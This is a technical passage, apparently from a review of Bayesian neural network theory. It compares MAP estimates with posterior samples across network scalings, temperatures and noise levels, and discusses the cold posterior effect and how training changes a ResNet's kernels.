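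Ordinary nonlinear networks were harder to describe because their activations are not Gaussian under the posterior. A Gaussian approximation to the activations gave the wrong kernels. A more flexible distribution, fitted by variational inference, closely matched the kernels from Langevin sampling.

These experiments are good evidence that the objective describes samples from the copied-label model. They do not show that a network with a single copy of the labels learns the same kernels, and the standard scaling predicts that such a network will not learn them if it is wide.

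Yang and colleagues also compute a "MAP" solution, the mode over the hidden features after averaging over the output weights. In the one-example network with one copied output per hidden unit, this mode satisfies K_1² + K_1 − y² = 0, so K_1 is 1.56. This is worse than the mode over all the weights, where K_1 is 2, because averaging over the output weights introduces the log-determinant of the likelihood without the volume term that would cancel it.

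### How large deviations select a kernel

*Beyond NNGP* studies the mean-field scaling in nonlinear networks, with the likelihood raised to the power N. It uses large-deviation theory, which describes probabilities that shrink exponentially. For a vector h of divided outputs, the prior probability is roughly

P(outputs ≈ h) ≈ e^(−N I(h))

where I is the rate function. A network can produce an unusual output through unusual output weights, an unusual hidden kernel, or both, and the most probable combination dominates. The rate is therefore a minimum over kernels:

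I(h) = min_κ { ½ hᵀκ⁻¹h + I(κ) }

Here I(κ) is the rate for the last hidden kernel to equal κ. In the one-example network it is ½(κ − log κ − 1), which is zero at κ = 1, the kernel of the infinite-width network. If the kernel is fixed at 1, an output of 2 has rate 2. If the kernel can change, the rate for this output is lowest at κ = 2.56, where it is 1.09. At N = 1000, letting the kernel change makes this output about e^909 times more probable.

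Conditioning on the data adds the squared-error loss to the rate. With a noise variance of 1 before the division by N, the posterior selects the kernel that minimises

I(κ) + ½ yᵀ(κ + I)⁻¹y

where the I inside the brackets is the identity matrix. *Beyond NNGP* proves that the minimiser differs from the NNGP kernel whenever the targets are not all zero. Feature learning therefore survives at infinite width under this scaling.

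The paper calls the function with the lowest posterior rate the "MAP prediction". This function is a mode over functions, not over weights. Its rate includes the volume of all the weight settings that produce it, which the density of a single weight setting leaves out. In the one-example network with this noise, the most probable function has an output of 1.31 and a kernel of 1.90, while both are 1 at the MAP estimate of the weights.

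The paper's numerical test used a network with 128 ReLU units and six training points from a step function. It sampled the posterior with Metropolis-corrected Langevin steps and recorded the prediction at x = 5. Under the mean-field scaling, the samples clustered around the predicted mode, with a mean of 1.94 and a standard deviation of 0.19. Under the standard scaling, the mean was 1.88 and the standard deviation was 1.98.

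The spread is much smaller because of the choice of model, not because the data were more informative. Under the mean-field scaling, the posterior over functions shrinks towards a single function as N grows, so getting error bars from a very wide network requires a different scaling.

### Theories of feature learning under Langevin training

Several recent theories treat noisy training as posterior sampling and then ask how the trained network depends on its scaling. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* matches the two term by term. Suppose the training loss is the squared error averaged over n examples, the weight decay adds γθ to the gradient, and each step of size η adds noise with standard deviation √(2τη). As η goes to zero, the weights settle into a distribution proportional to

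exp( −(1/τ) [ (γ/2) ‖θ‖² + average squared error ] )

This is a posterior with prior variance τ/γ and noise variance nτ/2. Lowering τ alone therefore changes the prior as well as the likelihood. Keeping the prior fixed requires lowering the weight decay γ in proportion to τ.

The same paper explains why the noise must decrease as the width grows. In its equations for a single hidden unit, the data's effect on the unit is inversely proportional to the product of the noise variance and the factor that divides the output. Under the standard scaling, this factor is √N and the noise is fixed, so the effect vanishes as the width N grows. Under the mean-field scaling, the factor is N but the noise variance falls as 1/N, so the effect stays the same.

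The paper also finds that feature learning can begin abruptly as the data set grows. In its main task, the network predicts the product of four out of 35 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. After the transition, only 9 of the 512 hidden units in a trained network correlated strongly with the target. A kernel averaged over all 512 units could easily hide a change in so few.

In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to recurrent networks, which reuse one set of weights at every time step. They give the output weights a prior variance proportional to 1/N² and make the temperature proportional to 1/N, which is the mean-field scaling in another form. They also train recurrent networks with Langevin noise to produce a cosine wave over ten time steps. The trained networks' kernels get closer to the predicted ones as the width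 increases.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses "MAP" in yet another sense. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues study an attention layer, which determines how much each position in a sequence draws on every other position. They integrate over the weights and then look for the most probable attention pattern, so their mode accounts for how many weight settings produce each pattern. Their scaling also shrinks the weights and the noise together. With softmax attention, the network switched abruptly to copying the previous token at around 300 training sequences, under both posterior sampling and ordinary training with Adam.

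Much of this literature contrasts lazy learning, in which the hidden kernels barely change, with non-lazy learning, in which they change substantially. *Langevin Learning Dynamics in Lazy and Non-Lazy Wide Neural Networks* (Avidan and Sompolinsky) compares the two in linear networks trained with Langevin noise and finds that non-lazy networks are more resilient to noise and to small initial weights.

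Increasing the number of examples can undo a non-lazy scaling. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (2024) divides both the output and the temperature by N, but finds that the output weights then grow with the number of examples and offset the division of the output. To prevent this, it also reduces the prior variance of these weights as the data set grows.

A wide network can also learn features without rescaling the output. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) keep the standard output scaling but let the number of examples grow in proportion to the number of weights. With enough data, hidden units align with individual units of the network that generated the targets.

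### Two ways to lower the temperature

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) separates two uses of the temperature T. One can raise the whole posterior to the power 1/T, which gives a cold posterior if T is below 1 and a warm one if T is above 1. Or one can apply the power to the likelihood alone, which is known as tempering:

- Cold posterior: [ p(Y | X, θ) p(θ) ]^(1/T)
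- Tempered likelihood: p(Y | X, θ)^(1/T) p(θ)

With Gaussian noise, tempering replaces the noise variance σ² with Tσ² and leaves the prior unchanged, as Zhang and Randrianarisoa point out. A cold posterior also multiplies every prior variance by T. Tempering generally changes the MAP estimate, but a cold posterior has the same MAP estimate at every T, because raising a density to a power does not move its maximum.

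As T goes to zero, a cold posterior concentrates on the MAP estimate, or on several if they are equally good. Tempering only the likelihood instead restricts the posterior to weights that fit the training data exactly. The prior still determines the relative probabilities of those weights, so the posterior remains spread over them.

In the one-example network with N = 1000 and negligible noise, the two limits differ greatly. The table also gives the standard deviation of the prediction for a new example that uses only the second input.

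| T | K_1, tempered likelihood | Prediction spread, tempered | K_1, cold posterior | Prediction spread, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.003 | 1.00 | 1.003 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.003 | 1.00 | 0.131 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 1.003 | 1.00 | 0.068 | 0.03 |
| Limit of 0 | 1.003 | 1.00 | 0.063 | 0 |

Papers often say "zero temperature" without saying which of the two they mean. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* means the tempered limit and stresses that the prior remains central there. *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* (2024) appears to mean the same, since its zero-temperature formula for the evidence still contains a squared-norm penalty from the prior. Readers can usually tell which is meant by checking whether the prior variance changes with T.

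A wider network needs a lower temperature for its samples to resemble the MAP estimate. In the one-example network, T must be well below 2|y|/√N. This threshold is 0.126 for a thousand hidden units and 0.004 for a million. With a million units and T = 0.01, K_1 is about five times its MAP value.

With one hidden layer, cooling to T = 1/√N shrinks the prior standard deviation of the output by a factor of √N, just as dividing the output by √N does. At N = 1000, this temperature gives K_1 = 0.081, and the MAP value is 78% of the posterior mean, as it is under the mean-field scaling. Cooling a standard network this far therefore amounts to choosing a model that learns features.

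#### How much tempering an approximation needs

Under the standard scaling, the exact posterior needs no tempering as the width grows, but the MAP estimate does. The MAP output of the one-example network is

y − Tσ²√N

or zero if this is negative. With σ = 0.1 and T = 1, the MAP output reaches zero at 40,000 hidden units, although the exact posterior still fits the target. The temperature has to fall as 1/√N to keep the MAP output constant.

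Zhang and Randrianarisoa find the same threshold for mean-field variational inference, which here fits separate Gaussians to the incoming and outgoing weights of each hidden unit. They prove that in linear networks with one hidden layer, the fitted means are all zero above a certain temperature. For the one-example network, this temperature is |y|/(σ²√N), where the MAP output also becomes zero. Below it, at most one hidden unit has a nonzero mean, and this unit alone fits the data.

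No single scaling of temperature with width lets the variational approximation recover both the mean prediction and the variance of the NNGP. A temperature proportional to 1/√N can recover the mean. One proportional to 1/N can recover the variance, but the mean then becomes the least-squares prediction. These results do not apply to Langevin samples, which approximate the exact posterior.

### Why the order of the limits matters

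A theory of noisy training can remove the noise before or after it lets the training time go to infinity, and the results may differ. Langevin sampling with a tempered likelihood follows

dθ = ½ [ ∇log p(Y | X, θ) + T ∇log p(θ) ] dt + √T dW

Setting T to zero removes both the prior and the noise, leaving gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent, on the training loss. Gradient flow stops as soon as the network fits the data, and its solution depends on the initial weights.

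For the one-example network at N = 1000 in whitened coordinates, gradient flow from weights close to zero ends at K_1 = 0.063, which is also the MAP value. If the weights start from a typical prior draw, it ends with K_1 near 1.

For any positive T, the effect of the chain's starting point decays over a time of order 1/T. Starting from K_1 = 0.063, the average kernel after time t is roughly 1 − 0.937 e^(−Tt). At t = 1000 it is about 1 if T = 0.01, but only 0.15 if T = 0.0001. Taking t to infinity at any fixed positive T therefore gives the posterior value, whereas taking T to zero first leaves K_1 at 0.063 for all t.

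Both orders appear in the literature on wide networks. *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts noiseless training of an infinitely wide network with training under weight decay and white noise. Noiseless training gives the predictions of the neural tangent kernel plus a term that depends on the initial weights. This kernel describes how a small gradient step on one example changes the output on another. With weight decay and noise, one can instead study the equilibrium distribution, which does not depend on the initial weights. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) derives the tangent-kernel dynamics from Langevin dynamics both by taking short times and by letting the temperature go to zero.

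In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, the weight decay is proportional to the temperature. As the temperature goes to zero, both the weight decay and the noise vanish, leaving ordinary gradient flow, but at any positive temperature the network eventually reaches a Bayesian equilibrium.

The order of the long-time and zero-temperature limits may not matter if the weight decay stays fixed while the noise goes to zero, which amounts to cooling the whole posterior. Gradient flow then keeps minimising the penalty even after it fits the data. In the one-example network, it converges to a MAP estimate from almost any starting point, and the equilibrium distribution concentrates on the set of MAP estimates. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) finds similar agreement for networks whose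 hidden units square their inputs. With positive regularisation, it recovers its gradient-flow results by taking the long-time limit and then the zero-temperature limit. The derivation assumes that the dynamics settle into a steady state.

Local minima can break this agreement. In a linear network with two or more hidden layers and weight decay, gradient flow that starts close enough to the all-zero minimum never escapes it. A Langevin chain does escape, but the expected time grows exponentially in 1/T. Barbier and colleagues found a similar problem without lowering the temperature. For some targets, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Adam could find the solution with aligned hidden units, but took time that grew exponentially with the number of inputs. In such cases, a theory of the equilibrium distribution may be correct but not describe any run of practical length.

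## Comparing the predictions

The MAP estimate and posterior samples can have very different hidden kernels and still make the same predictions. Whether their predictions match depends on the noise, the outputs and the activation function.

### Where the predictions agree

Take a deep linear network with one output and no noise. With the hidden layers held fixed, averaging over the output weights gives the mean prediction

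k\*ᵀ K_L⁻¹ y

where k\* lists the last hidden layer's kernel entries between the new input and each training example. Multiplying the whole kernel by a constant multiplies k\* by that constant and divides K_L⁻¹ by it, so the prediction stays the same. In the one-example network at N = 1000, a typical posterior draw has a hidden kernel 16 times larger than the MAP estimate, and both give an output of 2.

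The kernels of posterior samples can also differ from the MAP kernel in shape, but this does not change the mean prediction either. As in Hanin and Zlokapa's analysis, the data determine the network's coefficient vector θ only along the directions that the training inputs span. Flipping the sign of the first-layer weights along all the other directions leaves the fit and the prior density unchanged but reverses the sign of those directions' contribution to any prediction, so that contribution averages to zero over the posterior. It is also zero at the MAP estimate, because weights that do not affect the training outputs only add to the penalty. The posterior mean and the MAP estimate therefore both predict with the shortest θ that fits the data, as does the NNGP. This holds at any width and depth, and for several outputs if every example has a target for each output.

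### With noise, a wide MAP estimate predicts zero

If the targets are noisy, the mean prediction for fixed hidden layers becomes k\*ᵀ (K_L + σ²I)⁻¹ y. The kernel's scale now matters, because σ² stays the same when the kernel shrinks.

In the one-example network, the smallest penalty at which the weights can produce an output f is √N |f|. This is the minimum over K_1 of N K_1/2 + f²/(2K_1). The MAP output therefore minimises

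(y − f)²/(2σ²) + √N |f|

and for a positive target this gives the earlier formula at T = 1:

f = max(0, y − σ²√N)

The posterior mean output instead tends to y/(1 + σ²) as the network widens. For y = 2 and σ² = 0.1:

| N | MAP output | Posterior mean output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.68 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| 400 | 0 | 1.82 |
| 1000 | 0 | 1.82 |

The posterior standard deviation of the output is about 0.30 at the larger widths, so the MAP output is 2.7 standard deviations too low at N = 100 and 6 too low at N = 400. At N = 400, the penalty for an output of 1.82 is 36, but the log density of that output under the infinite-width prior over functions is only 1.7 below its maximum. The difference comes from the volume of weight settings that produce the output.

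#### The threshold for n examples

Now take a linear network with one hidden layer, one output, N_0 inputs and n examples. The smallest penalty for a coefficient vector θ is √(N_0 N) ‖θ‖, which follows from the same argument. Comparing the gradient of the squared error at θ = 0 with this penalty shows that the MAP prediction is zero for every input once

N ≥ yᵀ K_0 y / σ⁴

The threshold is 4/0.01 = 400 for the one-example network and 400n² for n copies of that example, so ten copies raise it to 40,000.

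The sum yᵀ K_0 y has n² terms. It grows as n² if the targets have a linear trend in the inputs and both the noise variance and the number of inputs stay fixed. If the targets are unrelated to the inputs, most terms cancel and the sum grows only as n.

For 1,000 examples with 100 independent inputs of unit variance, and a linear target function of the size expected under the prior, the threshold is about 12,000 hidden units when σ² = 1. It rises to about 1.1 million when σ² = 0.1. Complete collapse therefore requires a very wide network, noisy data or few examples.

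Below the threshold, the MAP prediction is the same as kernel regression with the input kernel, but with the noise variance σ² replaced by

σ² √(N/N_0) / ‖θ‖

where θ is the fitted vector. A network with 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, fitted to a function with ‖θ‖ = 1, thus smooths the data as if the noise variance were ten times its stated value.

The collapse is abrupt in deeper networks. With two hidden layers of width N, the penalty in the one-example case is (3/2) N^(2/3) |f|^(2/3), which rises steeply near f = 0. For y = 2 and σ² = 0.1, the MAP output drops from 1.02 at N = 31 to zero at N = 32, while the posterior mean still tends to 1.82 as N grows.

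### Several outputs and low-rank maps

With D outputs, θ becomes a matrix, and the penalty acts on its singular values. Jacot calls the smallest squared norm that can represent a function its representation cost. For a linear network with L hidden layers and one weight-decay coefficient, this cost is

(L + 1) Σ s_i^(2/(L+1))

where the s_i are the singular values of the map. With one hidden layer, it is twice their sum, which is known as the nuclear norm. As depth grows, each nonzero singular value contributes about the same amount whatever its size, so the cost per layer approaches the rank of the map. The width-scaled prior multiplies this cost by a constant that grows with the width.

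For one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the MAP estimate lowers each singular value of the least-squares map by σ²√(N_0 N)/n and sets it to zero if the result would be negative. In a wide network, the posterior mean multiplies all of them by n/(n + σ²N_0). With n = 1000, N_0 = 10, σ² = 1 and N = 1000, singular values of 1, 0.3 and 0.05 become

- 0.9, 0.2 and 0 at the MAP estimate
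- 0.99, 0.297 and 0.0495 under the posterior mean.

At N = 100,000, the MAP estimate sets all three to zero.

When targets are missing, the MAP and NNGP predictions can differ even without noise. Suppose there are two examples, each with a different active input, and two outputs. Three of the four targets are 1 and the fourth is missing. A MAP estimate with one hidden layer predicts 1 for the missing target, since this minimizes the nuclear norm. The NNGP treats the two outputs as independent and the two examples as unrelated, so it predicts 0. If the outputs do share structure, the MAP prediction is better. A bias toward low rank can therefore be useful, but the posterior of a wide network does not have one.

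### ReLU networks and kinks

In a ReLU network with one input, each hidden unit adds a kink, a point where the slope changes. A unit with input weight w, bias b and output weight v changes the slope by |vw| at x = −b/w. If the biases carry no penalty, the smallest penalty for a unit that makes this change is √N |vw| under the width-scaled prior. The smallest total penalty is therefore √N times the total change in slope, apart from a correction for the function's overall slope.

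*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) shows that fitting data with the smallest sum of squared weights gives a linear spline, which joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. A linear spline through n points has at most n − 2 kinks, even if the network has a million hidden units. *A function space analysis of finite neural networks* (2020) describes the penalty on squared weights as the L1 norm of the function's second derivative, and *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) studies the corresponding penalty for functions of several input variables.

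These results assume no penalty on the biases, whereas a Bayesian network normally has a prior on them too. If that prior has the same variance as the prior on the input weights, the penalty for a kink at position c is multiplied by √(1 + c²). The penalty still favours few kinks, but it is larger for kinks farther from zero.

The infinite-width posterior mean is kernel regression with the NNGP kernel. It corresponds to a penalty on the square of the second derivative, which favours many small bends over a few sharp ones. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the MAP function is a tent with its only kink at x = 1, and its value at x = 0.5 is 0.5. If the prior makes kinks equally likely everywhere and barely constrains the straight-line part, the posterior mean is a natural cubic spline, whose value at x = 0.5 is 0.69.

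Jacot shows that the representation cost per layer of a ReLU network tends to a value between two notions of rank as depth grows. The lower is the largest rank of the function's derivative matrix at any input, and the upper is the smallest number of dimensions through which the function can pass. At large enough depth, the penalised optimum is close to rank one regardless of the true function, because a nonlinear network can project all the inputs onto a line and still fit any finite data set. Jacot's bounds suggest that a larger data set widens the range of depths at which the network finds the true rank.

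### Predictive variance

A MAP estimate gives one function, so the only spread in its predictions is the noise variance σ². One can recover some of the missing uncertainty by fixing the hidden layers and averaging over the output weights. The predictive variance is then

σ² + k\*\* − k\*ᵀ (K_L + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*

where k\*\* is the new example's kernel entry with itself. The full posterior variance is the average of this expression over the hidden weights, plus the variance of the mean prediction as the hidden weights change. Using only the MAP hidden weights omits the second part and evaluates the first with an unrepresentative kernel. For a new example that uses only the unseen second input of the one-example network, this gives nothing beyond σ², although the posterior standard deviation of the output is about 1.

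Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, study when the omitted part matters. They replace the continuous prior on the hidden weights with a finite list of candidates. The posterior prediction is then exactly a mixture of Gaussians, one for each candidate, each weighted in proportion to how well its candidate explains the targets. Their network had one hidden layer of ReLU units, and they drew 200,000 candidates from a Gaussian.

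With ten input dimensions, up to 98% of the candidates had a weight above one in a million in some settings. An equal share would be five in a million, so the data barely distinguished between the candidates. Some of the mixtures had several separate peaks, which a prediction from a single weight setting could not represent. With 100 or 1,000 input dimensions and about as many hidden units as examples, often only one candidate had an appreciable weight. That candidate may just be the best of too few draws, so this result does not show that one mode is enough. Fisher and Marzouk note that the candidates' likelihoods spread out as the data set grows, so covering the space would take more candidates.

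Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 candidates designed to have the highest possible likelihood after averaging over the output weights. All of them had the same training error, but their predictions for new inputs differed, including when the width equalled the number of examples. The predictive variance grew as the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units increased in proportion. This shows that a mode can have the highest possible likelihood and still mispredict. It is less clear how often this happens under a Gaussian prior, because Fisher and Marzouk assigned the candidates' prior probability directly. An ordinary posterior would also depend on the volume around each candidate.

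### Does a kernel that can adapt predict better?

In 2020, Aitchison tested whether widening a Bayesian network can make its predictions worse. The networks were linear, with one hidden layer, four inputs, ten outputs and 20 training examples. A network of the same kind with one, two or four hidden units generated the targets. Aitchison estimated the evidence for each width by averaging the likelihood over 64,000 draws of the first-layer weights from the prior.

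The evidence and the predictive probability of test data were both highest when the fitted network's width matched the generating network's. Aitchison then changed the generating network's inputs, multiplying them by 100 in one version and setting all but the first to zero in another, while leaving the fitted networks' inputs unchanged. Both times, performance peaked at a certain width and fell beyond it.

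The one-example network shows why, because a narrow network can change the scale of its kernel to suit a surprising target, which the NNGP cannot do. Without noise, the evidence for a target of 2 is 0.036 with one hidden unit and 0.054 at infinite width. For a target of 5, it is 0.0012 with one hidden unit and 0.0000015 at infinite width. A larger prior variance would also help with the inputs multiplied by 100, so that version is a weak test of feature learning. The version with only one active input is a better test, because the kernel has to change shape. But the study compares widths under exact averaging and does not test MAP estimates.

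#### The regression benchmark

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared three methods on nine standard regression data sets: the deep kernel machine, MAP over the hidden features (which leaves out the volume term), and an NNGP whose kernels can change only through a few tuned settings. All three used deep Gaussian processes with two hidden layers and 300 inducing points, a subset of the examples that stands in for the full data set.

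The table gives the root-mean-square test error for some of the data sets.

| Data set | Examples | Deep kernel machine | MAP over features | NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 0.58 | 1.14 | 0.94 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 5.10 | 5.60 | 5.38 |
| Wine | 1,599 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 4.10 | 4.30 | 4.21 |

The deep kernel machine had the lowest average error on all nine data sets, although its lead over the NNGP on Boston housing was within the error bars. MAP over features was unstable on Boston housing and did not finish. On the other eight data sets, it did better than the NNGP on four and worse on four. Whether a kernel that can change improves predictions therefore depends on the objective that determines the change.

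Both the deep kernel machine and MAP over features are optima of the same copied-label model, found in different coordinate systems, so these numbers do not compare MAP with sampling. Neither is a MAP estimate over weights, and Yang and colleagues warn that the deep kernel machine, as a point estimate, lacks the protection against overfitting that a full posterior offers. The benchmark is good evidence that omitting the volume term harms predictions in this model, but weaker evidence about ordinary networks with one copy of the labels.

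Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2023), in *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines*, extended the method to images. Their largest model took about 77 GPU hours to train and reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best result for a kernel method at the time, and 72% on the harder CIFAR-100. They say this narrows but does not close the gap between kernel methods and finite networks.

### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study

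In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues made the most thorough attempt until then to sample the posterior of a modern network. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with full gradients and a Metropolis correction on a 20-layer residual network, using 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Each draw took 70,248 gradient steps and about an hour on 512 specialised processors. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240. The whole run needed as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

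The R-hat values showed that the chains agreed well on predictions but not on individual weights. For the same amount of computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. Accuracy rose slowly early in each run and levelled off after about 50 draws. One chain and the average of the other two chose the same class for 94.0% of the test images, so an approximate method can't be expected to agree with HMC much more often than that.

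The table compares HMC with methods that need much less computation. Its last column gives the accuracy on corrupted copies of the test images, such as copies with added noise.

| Method | Accuracy | Same class as HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 trained networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
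| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

On clean images, averaging over the posterior was clearly better than using one trained network. The trained network only roughly approximates the MAP estimate of the same posterior. Izmailov and colleagues tuned its weight decay separately, apparently to a value equivalent to a prior variance of 1/10, whereas HMC used 1/5. Each prior uses one variance for all layers, so the study does not test the width-scaled prior.

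SGLD was nearly as accurate as HMC but predicted different class probabilities. The average total variation distance between their predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.110, compared with 0.074 between the HMC chains. The ensemble was almost as close to HMC, at 0.115. Good test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that SGLD has reached the posterior.

#### Why the posterior did badly on corrupted images

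HMC was the least accurate method on the corrupted images, slightly behind even the single trained network. Izmailov and colleagues found the same problem in a small network trained on clean handwritten digits. When they added heavy noise to the test images, a single HMC sample classified about 20% of them correctly, while a network trained with SGD classified nearly 60% correctly.

The one-example network suggests a reason. If corruption sets its unused second input to 1, the output of a posterior draw changes by about 1 in a random direction, while the MAP output does not change. In images of digits, pixels near the edge that are black in every training image are also unused inputs. Averaging many draws cancels these random changes in a linear network, but evidently not fully in a deep classifier.

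The ranking of the methods fits this explanation. The samplers that matched HMC more closely on clean images were also less robust than plain SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly. They also found that lowering the temperature makes HMC more robust. In a cold posterior at T = 0.001, the weights on unused inputs have a standard deviation about 32 times smaller than at T = 1.

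### The cold posterior effect

If the prior and likelihood are correct, T = 1 should give the best predictions on average. The posterior predictive average is then the true distribution of a new target given the data, and predicting with that distribution maximizes the target's expected log probability.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that sampling at lower temperatures T gave better predictions. They used Langevin sampling with momentum, minibatches, preconditioning and a step size that repeatedly fell to zero. The accuracy and log likelihood of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 improved once T was below 1/10 and remained better down to T = 0.0001. At T = 1, it performed worse than a single network trained with SGD. The best temperatures for a text model that classified film reviews were between about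 0.01 and 0.2.

These temperatures move the samples towards the MAP estimate, but at T = 0.0001 the average over samples still beat the single trained network.

Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier papers on minibatch samplers had used temperatures below 1, sometimes by accident. One used T = 1/√n because of a programming mistake. Another used T = 1/5 because it counted the data five times to account for augmentation.

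To check the sampler, they generated data from networks drawn from the prior. Both their method and HMC performed best at T = 1 on these data, as an accurate sampler is theoretically guaranteed to do. This is good evidence that the sampler worked on these small networks. It also implies that the effect on real data comes either from a model that does not fit those data or from sampling errors that appear only in larger networks.

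#### Rival explanations and their tests

Curated labels are one possible cause. The makers of image data sets often keep only images whose label is clear. If S people label each image and the makers keep it only when all agree, the probability of the observed label is p(y | x, θ)^S. Counting each label once then understates the evidence, and tempering the likelihood with T = 1/S corrects this. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), Aitchison first proposed this explanation, and curation accounts for only part of the effect.

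Augmentation can understate the evidence in a similar way, because it adds shifted or mirrored copies of the training images but the usual code still counts each image once. Izmailov and colleagues reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, and the cold posterior effect disappeared. Changing the network's normalisation layers made no significant difference. They also ran HMC on the film reviews at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log likelihood, although lower temperatures gave slightly better calibration.

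Augmentation is hard to defend as a complete explanation because it concerns images, and Wenzel and colleagues also saw the effect on film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues did not see it on the same task, so the cause there is more likely to be the sampler or the prior variance. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* also cites work by Nabarro and colleagues (2022), in which the effect persisted even when the model accounted for augmentation in a principled way.

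A poor prior could have the same result, and Wenzel and colleagues suspected the usual Gaussian prior. The evidence is mixed. Fortuin and colleagues found that priors better suited to the architecture changed the strength of the effect. Using HMC on film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues obtained 86.6% accuracy with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. A wide range of prior variances also worked well. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* reports that priors chosen using data seem to weaken the effect in small models but strengthen it in large ones.

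*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the cold posterior effect always implies underfitting. When the likelihood is tempered, the posterior mean of the training log likelihood rises with 1/T, at a rate equal to the variance of that log likelihood under the tempered posterior. Cooling therefore always improves the fit to the training data. If it also improves the predictions, the posterior at T = 1 underfitted the data. This diagnosis is useful but doesn't really compete with the other explanations, because a bad prior, uncounted evidence and a crude approximation can all cause underfitting.

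The effect probably has no single cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with each of these three factors alone. So even if one of them produces the effect in one experiment, another may produce it elsewhere.

#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* tests how much the approximation contributes. It compares variational inference, a linearised Laplace approximation and methods that train several networks while pushing them apart. It combines each with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, except for those the Laplace approximation doesn't support. The experiments use temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, with three runs per setting and no data augmentation.

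The choice of prior made little difference. The approximation mattered much more:

- Mean-field variational inference had a pronounced cold posterior effect.
- The behaviour of the Laplace approximation varied.
- Among the methods that push networks apart, those that separate their predictions were more sensitive to temperature than those that separate their weights.

The experiments used no augmentation, so augmentation cannot explain the effect for variational inference. The approximation is a plausible cause, because Zhang and Randrianarisoa found a temperature threshold for it in linear networks. The paper also cites Odgers and colleagues (2026), who found that mean-field methods can overestimate the predictive variance and that cooling compensates for this. It recommends choosing the inference method and tuning the temperature on validation data before spending much effort on simple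 priors. The paper includes no Langevin or Hamiltonian sampler, so it does not settle whether the exact posterior needs cooling.

*Priors Matter* (2025) finds the effect in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards of its own actions. Colder posteriors performed better across five temperatures and 50 runs on a set of simple video games. The agent has no curated labels, so curation can't explain the effect here. It also starts with little data and uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore, which makes it more surprising that artificially lowering that uncertainty improves performance.

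## Judging which of the two an ordinarily trained network resembles

Most people train networks with SGD or Adam, use a weight decay that worked well before, and stop when the validation error levels off. The trained network is neither an exact MAP estimate nor a posterior sample. Its kernels, weight norms and dependence on the initial weights give some evidence of which it resembles more, if either.

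### How training changed the kernels of a ResNet

Aitchison used SGD to train a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of each minibatch. At several points in training, he computed the kernel after each block of layers on test images. He then correlated its entries with those of the kernel for the same architecture at infinite width, and with those of the label kernel, which is the output kernel for one-hot labels.

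He also measured how well each kernel explains the labels, using the labels' marginal likelihood under a Gaussian process. Its covariance was a weighted sum of the kernel and the identity matrix, with fitted weights. In addition, he calculated the share of each kernel's variance along the ten class directions.

| Measure | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the infinite-width kernel | High, slightly lower in later blocks | About 0.5 at the first layer, then falling almost to zero |
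| Correlation with the label kernel | Falls through the blocks | Strongly positive and rising through the blocks |
| Marginal likelihood of the labels | Close to the infinite network's, with a drop at the last block | Close to the infinite network's at first, then growing rapidly |
| Variance along the class directions | Very small throughout | Very small until the final block |

The eigenvalues were more surprising. In the infinite network, they fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank at every layer. The trained network's spectrum became flatter in the intermediate blocks, although one might expect it to get steadily steeper from block to block because the label kernel has only a few large eigenvalues, all equal. Only the last block had about ten large, roughly equal eigenvalues followed by much smaller ones. Aitchison suggests that the trained network keeps as much information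 about the image as possible and selects what is relevant at the end.

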